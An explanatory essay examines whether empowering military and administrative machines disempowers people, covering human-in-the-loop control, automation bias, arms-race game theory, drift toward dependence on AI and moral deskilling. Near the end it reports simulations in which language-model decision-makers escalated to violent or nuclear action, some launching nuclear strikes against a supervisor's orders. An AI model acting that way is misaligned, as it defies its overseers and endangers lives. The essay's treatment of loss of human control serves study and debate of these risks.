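# Military machines and human agency: does empowering machines disempower people?

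## What the claim says and whose agency it concerns

Armed forces have used weapons that steer themselves to a target since the Second World War. Software now also sorts their intelligence, proposes targets and plans supplies, and civil governments use similar systems to administer benefits, taxes and policing. One long-standing argument about these changes, the disempowerment claim, is that giving machines more control over force and administration leaves people with less power. People would lose human agency, meaning the ability to form a judgement, choose among real alternatives and have the choice make a difference.

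Several writers use language close to the claim that empowering machines disempowers people, but they don't mean the same thing by it. McCloskey, in *Closer to the Robo-Rubicon*, restates an argument he first made with the retired US general Robert Latiff, that "empowering robotic weapons systems with the decision to kill" devalues people and endangers democracy. Coker (2018), in *Still 'the human thing'?*, uses nearly the same words to describe a gain. He writes that we are "enhancing our agency further by empowering machines to manage us". One of his examples is monitors that track a drone pilot's heart rate and brain rhythms so that control of the aircraft can pass to someone else if the pilot is stressed. It is hard to see what agency that pilot has gained. Anthony Aguirre, whose essay the site *Keep the Future Human* promotes, goes furthest, arguing that superintelligent agents "would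 absorb power, not grant it".

### The argument in four premises

A machine's gain does not have to be a person's loss. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks which empirical claims must hold before AI empowerment leads to human disempowerment, and he works with an old distinction between "power to" and "power over". Power to do something has no fixed total. A ship's crew with a better radar can do more, and nobody need do less. Power over someone is closer to a contest, since one party's control usually comes out of another's. To get from machines that can do more to people who control less, the disempowerment claim needs some steps in between:

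1. Machines take over tasks in the use of force and in administration that people used to perform.
2. Those tasks carried choices. Whoever performed them could refuse, delay, make an exception or ask for a second look.
3. The choices do not reappear elsewhere, with other people or at another stage of the work.
4. The loss is hard to reverse.

Some researchers question whether machines are taking over at all. Ferguson (2025), in *Ghost in the Machine*, challenges the assumption that the United States can win wars with more machines and fewer people. He argues that when technological equals fight for survival, they escalate until only large numbers of humans can decide the outcome. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, holds that AI changes how personnel do their jobs rather than simply replacing them, though she notes that Japan and the United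 Kingdom see it as a way to make up for a shortage of recruits. Neither point refutes the premise, which concerns tasks rather than headcount. An army can grow while its members decide less. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* suggests that advanced machines could end humans' position as the only decision-makers in war, which the stirrup, firearms and the atomic bomb did not.

Only some of the tasks given to machines involved a choice worth keeping. A homing torpedo steers itself, and the crew that fired it cannot call it back, but a person has already decided to destroy the ship. For that reason, the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) separates such munitions from autonomous weapons. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd, by contrast, can disobey, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether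 AI systems in control of dangerous weapons can leave room for human disobedience. Outside the military, participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, similarly distinguished between how much work an agent should do and who should keep authority over consequential decisions.

### Agency, latitude and the autonomy of machines

Bode defines human agency as the capacity to decide and act. She prefers the term to "human control" because debates about control first focused on the moment a weapon fires, but people also shape the outcome much earlier, when they design a system or prepare its data. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* points out that a person can have full command of her actions even when the reasoning behind them came from somewhere else, and that a system can steer her without her noticing by fixing the number and variety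 of options on the screen. This is a good reason to count forming a judgement, as well as choosing, as part of agency.

Latitude is the range of options, including refusal and delay, that a person still has when a decision is due. Two officers might have the same rank and the same legal authority to approve an attack, but one has an hour and a spare drone to send for another look, while the other has nine seconds and a button. The second officer has less latitude, even though nobody has taken away any of that officer's powers.

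"Autonomy" means self-government when applied to a person, but for a machine it means roughly how far the machine operates without someone directing it. Massie, a Royal Air Force officer, describes a range from remote control, where the machine has no authority to decide anything, to operation without human supervision. Even an unsupervised weapon has no values or reasons of its own. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* says it is unclear in what sense such systems are autonomous at all, and judges weapons completely beyond human control to be largely a conceptual possibility. This seems right for complete independence but too reassuring about narrower kinds, since Bode cites reports of Ukrainian loitering munitions, drones that circle until a target appears, striking without human approval in the last stage of an attack. A machine's autonomy can also rise without a person's falling, and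 Massie thinks armed forces will have to "trust machines and free decision makers" together.

### A strike, from sensor to approval

An invented case shows where choices occur in an artillery strike. A drone films a lorry under some trees, twelve kilometres behind the front. Image-recognition software labels it a rocket launcher, with 91 per cent confidence. A second program compares the lorry's position with those of earlier launches, ranks it fourth in a list of forty targets and proposes a nearby artillery battery to fire on it. An analyst looks at the picture and passes it on to a commander, who approves the strike, and the battery fires.

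John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a military theorist, described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster leaves its opponent responding to a situation that has already passed. In the strike, the drone observes, the software labels and ranks targets, the commander decides and the battery acts. Labelling and ranking belong to the orienting step, because they make sense of what the camera shows. They settle most of what the commander could decide about the lorry before she sees it, and she never sees the targets that the software left out.

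All the software in this example supports decisions. It sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Bode distinguishes descriptive uses (collecting and organising the data), predictive uses (finding the pattern in earlier launches) and prescriptive uses (proposing the battery). An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If the commander had sent a loitering munition to hit any launcher it detected in that wood, she would have chosen the area and the hour, but no person would have selected the lorry as a target.

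The usual terms describe the person's position relative to this loop. With a human in the loop, the battery cannot fire until the commander approves. With a human on the loop, it fires after, say, thirty seconds unless she stops it. With a human out of the loop (Bode writes "off the loop"), she can neither approve the firing nor stop it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, treats these positions as a scale of delegated authority and warns that time pressure and complexity can make military oversight more formal than meaningful. This concern leads to the demand for meaningful human control, a standard under which people must understand, direct and answer for a system's use of force, not just formally approve it.

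Approval can become a formality through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Suppose a later frame plainly shows the lorry carrying irrigation pipes, but the analyst still passes it on because the label reads "launcher". Bode reports that such deference increases under stress, and that the crews of some air defence systems have only seconds to authorise fire. Stanford FSI's article adds that oversight is plausible if the human has independent inputs, but may be illusory if she relies on the same ones as the machine. An analyst who has only the drone's picture and the software's label is badly placed to catch the software's mistake. A person's position relative to the loop is therefore a poor measure of her agency. A supervisor on the loop with time, a telephone and her own scouts may have more agency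 than an approver in the loop who has none of these.

### Who gains and who loses

At least three parties have agency in the strike, and one can gain it while another loses it. The operator or soldier is the most visible. Computer Weekly's *Autonomous weapons reduce moral agency and devalue human life* quotes Neil Renic, a critic of autonomous weapons, as saying that people inside intensified systems of violence "are often disempowered, or disempower themselves, as moral agents". An analyst can disempower herself, for example, by surrendering a judgement that nobody forbade her to make.

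Commanders and political leaders are in a different position. A commander with forty targets instead of five can do more, and depends less on subordinates who might refuse. But she can also lose agency if the target list and the tempo leave her nothing to do except keep up. Citizens take no part in the strike, so their agency over it is political leverage, the influence they have because rulers need their labour, taxes, service or obedience, together with whatever votes and courts allow them. *Liberty by Design*, a self-published book, argues that automating the military and the executive without also upgrading checks and balances would give leaders so much power "that we may never be free again". The book still favours modernising both institutions to keep the United States dominant, but objects to leaders holding the new power without stronger checks.

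This shows that the premise that choices do not reappear elsewhere is ambiguous. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a few companies and models taking over decisions that millions of people used to make, which could concentrate power in small groups or shift it away from humans entirely. In the first case the choices reappear higher up, and citizens lose what owners or rulers gain. An expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, gives a commercial example in which people hand their decisions to tools from the same two companies and the owners' influence grows. Pointing out that a programmer or minister still decides therefore answers the claim that humanity loses agency, but not the claim that soldiers or citizens do.

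Letting a machine act in a person's place is sometimes clearly a good exchange. McCloskey opposes lethal autonomy but accepts Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx guns on American ships, which shoot down incoming fire automatically, because people cannot react fast enough. An operator who lets such a system fire gives up a choice he could not have made in time, while the people it protects keep their full ability to make their own choices.

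### Delegation that people can take back

Delegation means giving a task or decision to a machine or another person, with or without the means of taking it back. A general who leaves a decision about a bridge to a colonel has delegated, but nobody would call the general disempowered. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, says that deferring to a machine is not inherently a problem either. It also separates disempowerment in a particular situation from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, which is more permanent and affects whole institutions. The survey of specialists blurs the line between delegation and disempowerment, because its definition of "loss of human agency and autonomy" begins with humans delegating key decisions to AI systems. If delegation already counts as disempowerment, the claim that empowering machines disempowers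 people is true by definition and therefore not very informative.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) offer a better test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They write that delegation alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. If the army in the example has kept its analysts in practice, so that it can switch the targeting software off for a month and still find launchers, and if the legislature can cut the programme's budget, then the army has only delegated. If it dismissed the analysts years ago, and its rivals would overrun it during that month, its right to switch the software off is only formal. Neither army can reverse a strike, just as a navy can't reverse a torpedo's run, but the premise about reversal concerns the arrangement, which navies could end by no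 longer buying torpedoes.

Several papers describe how handing control to machines might become hard to reverse. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reproduces a passage in which people drift into such deep dependence on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide", without ever surrendering power or having it seized. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a more immediate pressure, in which commanders who struggle to keep pace with tools meant to advise them hand over more control. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaders who want to undo automated military policies find it difficult in practice and look weak to their constituents. Both this scenario and the passage about drift are speculative. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* agrees that automation has made the United States less resilient, but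 calls the loss "not fated but a choice", the product of a military philosophy that people can abandon.

Sienicki and Sienicki reserve "permanent human disempowerment" for humanity losing, for good, any meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course. The claim about armies and governments requires much less: it is enough that the people who lost a choice cannot realistically recover it before the next war or election. Proving such a loss would not prove that it was wrong. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) concedes that people already trade small liberties, such as shouting "fire" in a crowded theatre, for a safer life among others, and asks who would get to decide on a trade as large as giving up most human agency.

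Disagreement over these premises produces five positions. Some defenders of the claim say that military competition pushes people out of decisions, others that daily work with machines weakens moral judgement, and others that rulers who need fewer people can ignore more of them. Some critics reply that delegation extends human choice, and others that whether machines disempower people depends on institutions. The five positions differ on whether a person who approves a machine's recommendation is still choosing, who gains the choices she loses, and whether armies and governments can take back the decisions they have handed over.

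## The argument that military competition pushes people out of decisions

Some defenders of the disempowerment claim expect machines to take over military decisions from people even if no government wants that. They argue that machines act faster than people and that the slower side in a war is at a disadvantage, so an army that insists on human decisions will sooner or later face a faster army that doesn't.

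The worry about speed is much older than today's targeting software. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that building a machine does not guarantee that people can intervene in what it does. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they make, but if understanding takes longer than the machine's task, their criticism comes too late to matter. His example is a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

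Wiener also distinguished being able to stop a machine from knowing when to stop it. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch has a similar problem if the machine processes its data faster than he can follow. The switch gives him more control only if he can tell in time that he should use it. Wiener thought that learning machines might well control the button in a nuclear war, and that they would have to train on war games because no one would survive a real nuclear war to collect experience from it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine could win on points while destroying the country.

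Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, gave a reason why even a government persuaded by this might feel compelled to build such machines. Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, predicted that weapons would become so fast, small and numerous that humans could not direct a battle, which would force armies to give the weapons more autonomy. A press report from the first months of the war in Afghanistan, which I. M. Esperto copied to a pilots' forum, quotes him as saying that this was "not a consideration for the remote science-fiction future". Both armies in Ukraine have since launched small drones by the thousand, as he predicted, but human pilots steered most of them for much of that war, so large numbers alone have not forced people out of decisions.

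The current version of the argument puts more emphasis on dependence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an "erosion of control" that requires neither a coup nor a rebellious machine. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.) In its account, organisations first let AI systems write emails, then run projects, then manage supply chains too complex for any person to manage. Each step saves time or money. Authority passes to the machines through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Eventually, a state that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger itself because its rivals would outmatch it. Most of the passage is about the economy, and its short paragraph on the military offers reasoning but no cases. It is still the clearest explanation of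 how individually sensible decisions could create a dependence that is hard to reverse.

### From approval to dependence

Suppose that, in the earlier artillery example, the forty targets on the commander's list are all rocket launchers that have just fired and will drive away in ten minutes. She spends a minute on each, so she approves about ten strikes and about thirty launchers escape. Her opponent lets software fire without approval and hits most of her launchers. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet, argues that AI can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person has to decide.

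The piece draws its evidence from computer security, citing the Zero Day Clock, which tracks the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. If a defender's software can write a repair in minutes but a person must review it first, the attack may come before the review is finished. However, defenders often face delays that removing the reviewer would not fix. Hendrycks and colleagues note that critical infrastructure can go unrepaired for years because the system has to keep running, the software's developer has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version.

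In the artillery example, the commander's army responds by no longer requiring her approval for each strike and instead giving her thirty seconds to object. With forty countdowns running at once, she has three-quarters of a second for each. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* reports that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information, suppress doubt and conform with expectations. The one-minute figure is approximate, and a practised crew will recognise a familiar threat sooner, but nobody will weigh evidence about a lorry in three-quarters of a second, so her supervision is nominal.

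A reviewer can catch some errors without redoing the software's work, because checking a result can be much quicker than producing it. An officer who knows that a village clinic uses lorries of the same type can strike one entry off the list without examining the other thirty-nine. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief accepts that some reviewers catch errors that AI is bad at recognising, but it argues that human review either repeats the software's work, which defeats much of the purpose of having the software, or serves no purpose. That argument holds when the reviewer lacks independent information or the time to use it.

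If the army then lets its analysts fall out of practice because they no longer change the results, it becomes dependent on AI. Going back to human approval would mean fighting at a quarter of the pace with people who can no longer find a launcher themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues nonetheless advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into command, and they list keeping meaningful human control over command among the problems that have no purely technical solution. This advice is consistent with their warning about dependence, because they also argue that abstaining is unsafe.

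### A game between two states

A simple game with invented numbers shows how two states could both drop human approval even though both would be better off keeping it. If only one state drops approval, it gains a military advantage worth 10 points and its rival loses 10. If both drop it, neither has an advantage. Each state that drops approval also raises the chance of an accidental war, which lowers both states' scores by 3. In the table, state A's score comes first.

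| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 0, 0 | −13, 7 |
| **A drops approval** | 7, −13 | −6, −6 |

If B keeps approval, A scores 7 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A scores −6 by dropping it and −13 by keeping it. Dropping approval is therefore A's dominant choice, because A scores higher that way whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both drop approval and score −6, when both would have scored 0 by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Once both states have dropped approval, restoring it alone is unsafe, because the state that does so falls from −6 to −13.

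The result changes if the expected loss from accidents exceeds the advantage of dropping approval. With a loss of 12 instead of 3, a state that drops approval alone scores −2, which is worse than the 0 it scores when both keep it. If its rival has already dropped approval, it scores −24 by following and −22 by holding back. Each state therefore does better by keeping approval whatever its rival does, and neither needs a treaty to do so. The turning point is a loss of 10. If an accidental war would set each state back 1,000 on the same scale, a loss of 10 corresponds to an added risk of 1 per cent, and the original loss of 3 to 0.3 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an accidental war that finely, so two governments with identical interests might reach opposite conclusions.

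Rivalry may also lead a government to accept more risk. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. They are writing about AI that develops its own successors, not about approving strikes, but officials face similar pressure in both cases.

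The accident risk from two automated forces might be greater than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose accidents reduce each state's payoff by 3 when one state drops human approval, but by 20 when both do. If its rival has dropped approval, a state now does better by keeping it (−13) than by dropping it (−20). If its rival keeps approval, the state still does better by dropping it (7) than by keeping it (0), so neither choice is dominant any more. Each state wants to be the only one without human approval, and has a reason to drop it early and openly so that the other holds back. In this game, which game theorists call chicken, fear of accidents can encourage a race as well as prevent one.

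Verification works differently, by raising the chance that cheating is detected. In an example with the original numbers, both states promise to keep approval, and each will drop it if it catches the other cheating. A state that cheats scores 7 if its rival notices nothing and −6 if its rival finds out in time. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, cheating scores 3.1 on average and is the better choice. At 60 per cent it scores −0.8, so honesty is better, and the turning point is about 54 per cent. Even then, a state that is sure its rival will cheat does better to drop approval at once. Inspection helps two states that expect each other to comply, but it can't create that expectation by itself.

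A 54 per cent chance of detection would be hard to reach. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI systems offer no comparable physical measurement. The defence analyst Shurkin, in *The Future of War Part 1*, adds that all or most modern weapons can already operate fully automatically or could with an easy modification. A state could therefore pass an inspection and then switch its weapons to fully automatic operation.

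Hendrycks and colleagues call an unverified moratorium on AI development toothless for a similar reason. They prefer deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. That might work against a data centre visible to satellites, but it is hard to see how it would work against a software setting in a missile launcher.

### Selection and drift

States in the game calculate their payoffs, but in 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a way for competition to produce a similar result over decades without anyone calculating. His theory, military–economic adaptationism, is a form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies more than societies shape technology. Most scholars mention that view only to dismiss it. Dafoe told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that technology only opens the door and "it's military economic competition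 that forces us through". In his account, any group may ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

The process resembles natural selection. Societies differ in how they use a technology, some win, and the winners' practices spread by imitation or conquest. Dafoe accepts that scholars who stress human choice can also be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. For example, the officers in one procurement office may be able to choose whether a new drone needs human approval, while over fifty years competition among many rival states may put every state that chose approval at a disadvantage.

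Military competition pushes people out of decisions only if several conditions hold. Competition must be severe enough that a state that declines the technology loses territory, wealth or independence. Rivals must be able to copy the practice and unable to agree to hold back. Most importantly for this argument, the advantage must come from removing people from decisions. If it comes from better sensors and cheaper missiles, a state can buy those and still require human approval.

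Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and that competition between states makes leaders more willing to promote it. This supports the condition about severity. Japan is a familiar example. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, it faced little foreign threat and let its gunmaking decline, though historians dispute by how much. After American warships arrived in 1853, it rearmed within a generation. But this evidence doesn't show that threatened states must also hand decisions to machines. A state could buy drones and still require a person to approve each strike.

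Langdon Winner, a political theorist, described a less forceful process in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He thought strict determinism was too strong a claim and wrote of drift instead. People make many narrow choices about technology, each for its own reasons, and the choices interact in ways that nobody foresaw or approved. Afterwards people adjust their aims to suit the systems they have, which Winner called reverse adaptation. For example, an army might move its analysts to other work to save on salaries and find a year later that it can't check its targeting software. It might then redefine good targeting as processing many targets.

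Hendrycks and colleagues combine drift and selection. The small decisions they describe, each justified by time or cost, are drift, while their claim that rivals would outmatch a force without AI is selection. An army that has drifted can recover on its own by hiring and training analysts, but an army under selection also needs its rivals to change. The two are easy to confuse after the fact. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing. Forecasters run the same risk when they see that an army has automated a task and conclude that it had no alternative.

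### Speed and effectiveness

Competition rewards armies that win, and deciding faster doesn't always help them win. If half the launchers on the list are plywood decoys, the automated battery wastes its shells sooner than the commander would have. Opponents also adapt. The military historian Trevor Dupuy thought human ingenuity had offset more lethal weapons in the past. The Dupuy Institute, which continues his work, expects this to go on and doubts that robotics and AI will be an exception. In the game, if adaptation cuts the advantage of dropping approval from 10 to 2 while the loss from accidents stays at 3, the only state to drop approval scores −1, and keeping approval becomes the dominant strategy.

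Armies also have difficulty learning what works, because wars between major powers are rare, whereas firms compete in markets every day. Between wars, armies make choices based on exercises, budgets and beliefs about the next war. They can favour speed because the exercises scored speed, which is Wiener's worry about the war game applied to a whole army.

Beliefs about the next war also differ within a single service. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes forecasts of a "hyperwar" in which human decisions are almost absent, and contrasts them with the US Marine Corps doctrine that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" and requires experience and creative ability. In peacetime, nobody can show which view is right, and governments have more freedom to choose than Dafoe's mechanism suggests.

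What armies have done so far is ambiguous evidence for the argument. According to Shurkin, Western armed forces still insist on a human in or on the loop for lethal action, although they could easily remove that person from most weapons. The competitive pressure may be weak, or these forces may just not have fought an equal recently. Ukraine's reported strikes without human approval in the last stage of an attack favour the second explanation. But jamming explains those strikes at least as well as speed does, because a drone that has lost its radio link can either finish the attack by itself or fail. Jamming therefore gives defenders of the argument another reason to expect competition to push people out of decisions, even where people are fast enough.

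### Accidental escalation at machine speed

The game assigned accidental war a fixed penalty, but fast systems on both sides could cause the accident. Suppose state A's air defence software classifies a radar switching on across the border as preparation for an attack, and jams it. State B's software classifies jamming as the start of an attack and fires at the jammer. A's software returns fire. People are killed before either commander has read the first alert, even though every system followed its rules.

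The sociologist Charles Perrow called failures of this sort "normal accidents". He argued that when a system's parts interact in complex ways and one event quickly leads to the next, some combination of ordinary events will eventually cause a disaster that no designer anticipated. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the idea to autonomous weapons and treats competition as an additional source of danger. An opponent will look for situations that a system handles badly, and neither side can test its system against the other's beforehand.

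Financial markets have already had accidents like this. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive US share prices down by about nine per cent, though they recovered most of the loss within the hour. The fall in the main futures contract ended after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Two armies have no equivalent authority to impose a pause. Requiring a person to approve each shot creates a pause, even if her judgment is no better than the software's, because the delay gives somebody time to telephone the other side.

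Simulations with language models raise a related concern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five models acted as military or foreign policy decision-makers for different nations. Their options ranged from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. All five models escalated early, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that stronger reasoning did not eliminate this behavior.

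Developers have since replaced these models. The experiments also simulated heads of state rather than air defence batteries, so they are more relevant to handing strategy to machines than to speed. The risk of accidental escalation gives governments a selfish reason to keep people in the loop, which weakens the competition argument's claim that removing them is inevitable. But if governments remove them anyway, that risk makes the loss of agency worse, because leaders could find themselves at war without having chosen it.

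### Decisions that can wait

Many military decisions aren't urgent. Deciding whether to go to war, where to attack, which weapons to buy and whom to promote takes days, months or years, so saving a minute on approval gains nothing. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief limits its case to "a specific class of decisions" in which speed determines the outcome, and says that people add real value in planning, intelligence analysis, logistics and personnel. In the game, dropping approval for such work brings almost no advantage, so even a small risk of error is reason enough to keep approval. The competition argument is therefore strongest for missile defence, network defence and fights between large groups of drones.

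The argument's defenders have two replies. The first is that faster fighting leaves leaders less time to decide. If automated systems begin exchanging fire within seconds, a president who expected a week of diplomacy may have an hour, and her staff will want software to prepare her options. The second is that an army can come to depend on software even without time pressure. After years of saving money on people, it can lose the ability to plan a campaign without software, just as it lost the ability to find launchers. But competition doesn't force this second kind of loss, because the army could pay its planners to stay in practice without giving its rival an advantage in speed.

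Missile warning is harder to classify. A leader who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way might have ten minutes to respond. That is enough time to decide, but not to check independently whether the warning is true.

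## The argument that working with machines weakens moral judgement

A commander with enough time to decide may still lose agency if working with the machine has weakened her judgement. The political theorist Elke Schwarz makes this argument in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* about AI-enabled weapons that keep a person in or on the loop. She thinks such systems gradually take away the scope a person needs to act as a moral agent. If she is right, people could lose agency even in an army that keeps them involved in every decision.

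### From neutral tool to reduced role

Schwarz thinks that tools change what people do and what they consider worth doing. An everyday example in her *Silicon Valley Goes to War* is the red symbol that a messaging app displays when a message arrives. She comes to expect it, and being ready to react becomes normal. She therefore rejects the view that technology is a neutral tool. On that view, the person who uses a rifle or a targeting program supplies its purpose and answers for the result, and she grants that this is practical because it makes clear whom to hold accountable. Schwarz draws on theorists who credit objects with a kind of agency, but her argument needs only the weaker claim that design influences choice, which many people who call technology a tool would accept.

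The rest of her argument follows the order of a strike, starting with how software narrows down what counts as a target. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to help armoured vehicles find and engage targets three times faster than crews could manually. The Army stressed that the system would only give the crew a list of "objects of interest" and would not decide whether any of them was hostile. But a crew working through such a list has little reason to think about what is missing from it, or to consider attacking nothing on it.

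The software also presents the world as data, so it leaves out whatever it can't encode. Schwarz says AI recognises fixed categories such as chairs and cats quite reliably, but has more trouble with friendship, enmity and culture. In the artillery example, the drone can't distinguish a driver whom soldiers forced into the lorry at gunpoint from a volunteer.

Software may also rely on features that no person would use. Schwarz cites a program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. This example is weaker than it looks, because Marco Ribeiro and his colleagues built the program with photographs deliberately chosen to mislead it, to test whether explanations would help people notice the fault. The explanations did help, so engineers can make some systems easier to understand. Schwarz acknowledges this progress but expects the problem to persist, because the systems that cope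 best with complicated surroundings tend to be the hardest to understand.

Next, the system can rush the people using it. Schwarz shares Wiener's fear that people will understand too late, and draws on the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's point that people reason deliberately about unfamiliar or weighty matters and automatically about routine ones. Automatic reasoning, like hurried thinking, tends to suppress doubt. Schwarz thinks that targeting systems encourage automatic reasoning, and that their predictions and recommendations create a sense of urgency. If so, a commander could feel rushed even when the battle doesn't require her to hurry.

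This leaves the person reduced to approving or rejecting, and she tends to treat the machine as the expert and herself as the novice. Schwarz takes her account of moral responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. A responsible person must see herself as a moral agent, know enough to foresee the likely results, and reach her decision by a process that is her own. A commander who can't tell why the software ranked the lorry fourth may fail the second condition, and perhaps the third. Schwarz concedes that training might help, but frequent updates can leave an operator with an outdated idea of how the system behaves.

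These conditions for responsibility are philosophical, but whether a particular system stops people from meeting them is an empirical question, and Schwarz answers it largely from general tendencies. She concludes that nobody can ensure the conditions for moral agency with these weapons, but the same is true of many older ones. A rifleman in a night ambush may not foresee the results of firing either. A fairer test would compare the same officers with and without the software, as some experiments on deference and the sense of control roughly do. Schwarz calls her position doubtful rather than certain, and she still values meaningful human control as a legal safeguard.

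### Moral deskilling

A career spent in a reduced role might also change the person. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) calls this danger moral deskilling, the loss of skill in moral judgement through lack of practice. She starts from Aristotle's idea that people acquire virtues by exercising them. People learn honesty by telling the truth many times, at first guided by an honest person, until they know whom to tell, when and how much. Soldiers likewise learn to use force with restraint by making decisions about force.

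Vallor argues that approving or vetoing a machine's decisions takes a narrower set of skills than making them. A person who supervises dozens of drones may have less discretion than an air traffic controller. Vallor also says that a supervisor can overrule a decision well only if she has made many similar decisions, learned from her mistakes and been corrected by experts. The first people to supervise a new system may have this experience, because they did the work before the software arrived, but their successors may not. A trial with today's officers could therefore miss the problem.

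Suppose an analyst used to judge 200 possible targets a year, and software now handles 190 of them. She judges only the ten that the software couldn't classify, so she faces the hardest cases with a twentieth of her former practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much the same problem in automated industrial plants in 1983.

Moral judgement can weaken even without an automated weapon. Vallor discusses an algorithm from the US military academy at West Point that ranked the members of a terrorist network and tended to place mid-level lieutenants above their commanders. Soldiers could capture or kill a lieutenant by conventional means without anyone on the mission having judged whether he should be a target.

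Vallor calls deskilling an empirical question that depends on how people use a technology. There is some evidence of it for technical skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, after AI assistance became routine at four Polish clinics, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors found growths fell from 28 to 22 per cent. But the study was observational and did not test moral judgement. There seem to be no comparable measurements of officers' decisions about force. Vallor also notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and that templates and decision trees alone can discourage moral reasoning in an army.

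Vallor's claim that moral deskilling would be bad even if machines made equally good or better decisions is philosophical. She compares it with the loss of craft skills, which people regret even when factories make good furniture. The comparison is weak, because a family that survives because of a more accurate machine has little reason to regret a soldier's lost practice. Vallor accepts that fewer civilian deaths would have to count in the machines' favour. Her stronger reason is that military virtue keeps soldiers within a moral community. It can restrain how they treat civilians and even enemies, and it helps their own society to welcome them home. Whether an army that fought mainly with machines would lose those benefits is again an empirical question.

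Military writers have since taken up the idea. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Protecting Our Warrior Ethos Tomorrow* repeats the warning for forces that let machines make judgements such as how valuable a target is or how many casualties to expect. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, applies it to remote warfare, where checklists and prompts may replace moral judgement. But he adds that remote systems can reduce errors by giving crews more time to verify a target.

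### Commanders' wisdom and intuition

Recent versions of the argument concern commanders and their staffs more than the people who operate weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, use Aristotle's term *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and decide well. They argue that deference is also a habit, and that repeating it shapes character as much as repeated independent judgement does. A commander's own judgement could thus get worse even as software improves her decisions, which would matter once she had to work without the software.

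They borrow another of Aristotle's terms, *akrasia*, or weakness of will, to describe the temptation to take the quick answer instead of developing one's own judgement. Their main case is Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza, where they say decisions that had taken people minutes or hours took seconds. But they leave open whether the leaders involved lost any moral skill. The case is evidence of pressure on judgement, but their prediction about the long-term effect of that pressure remains untested.

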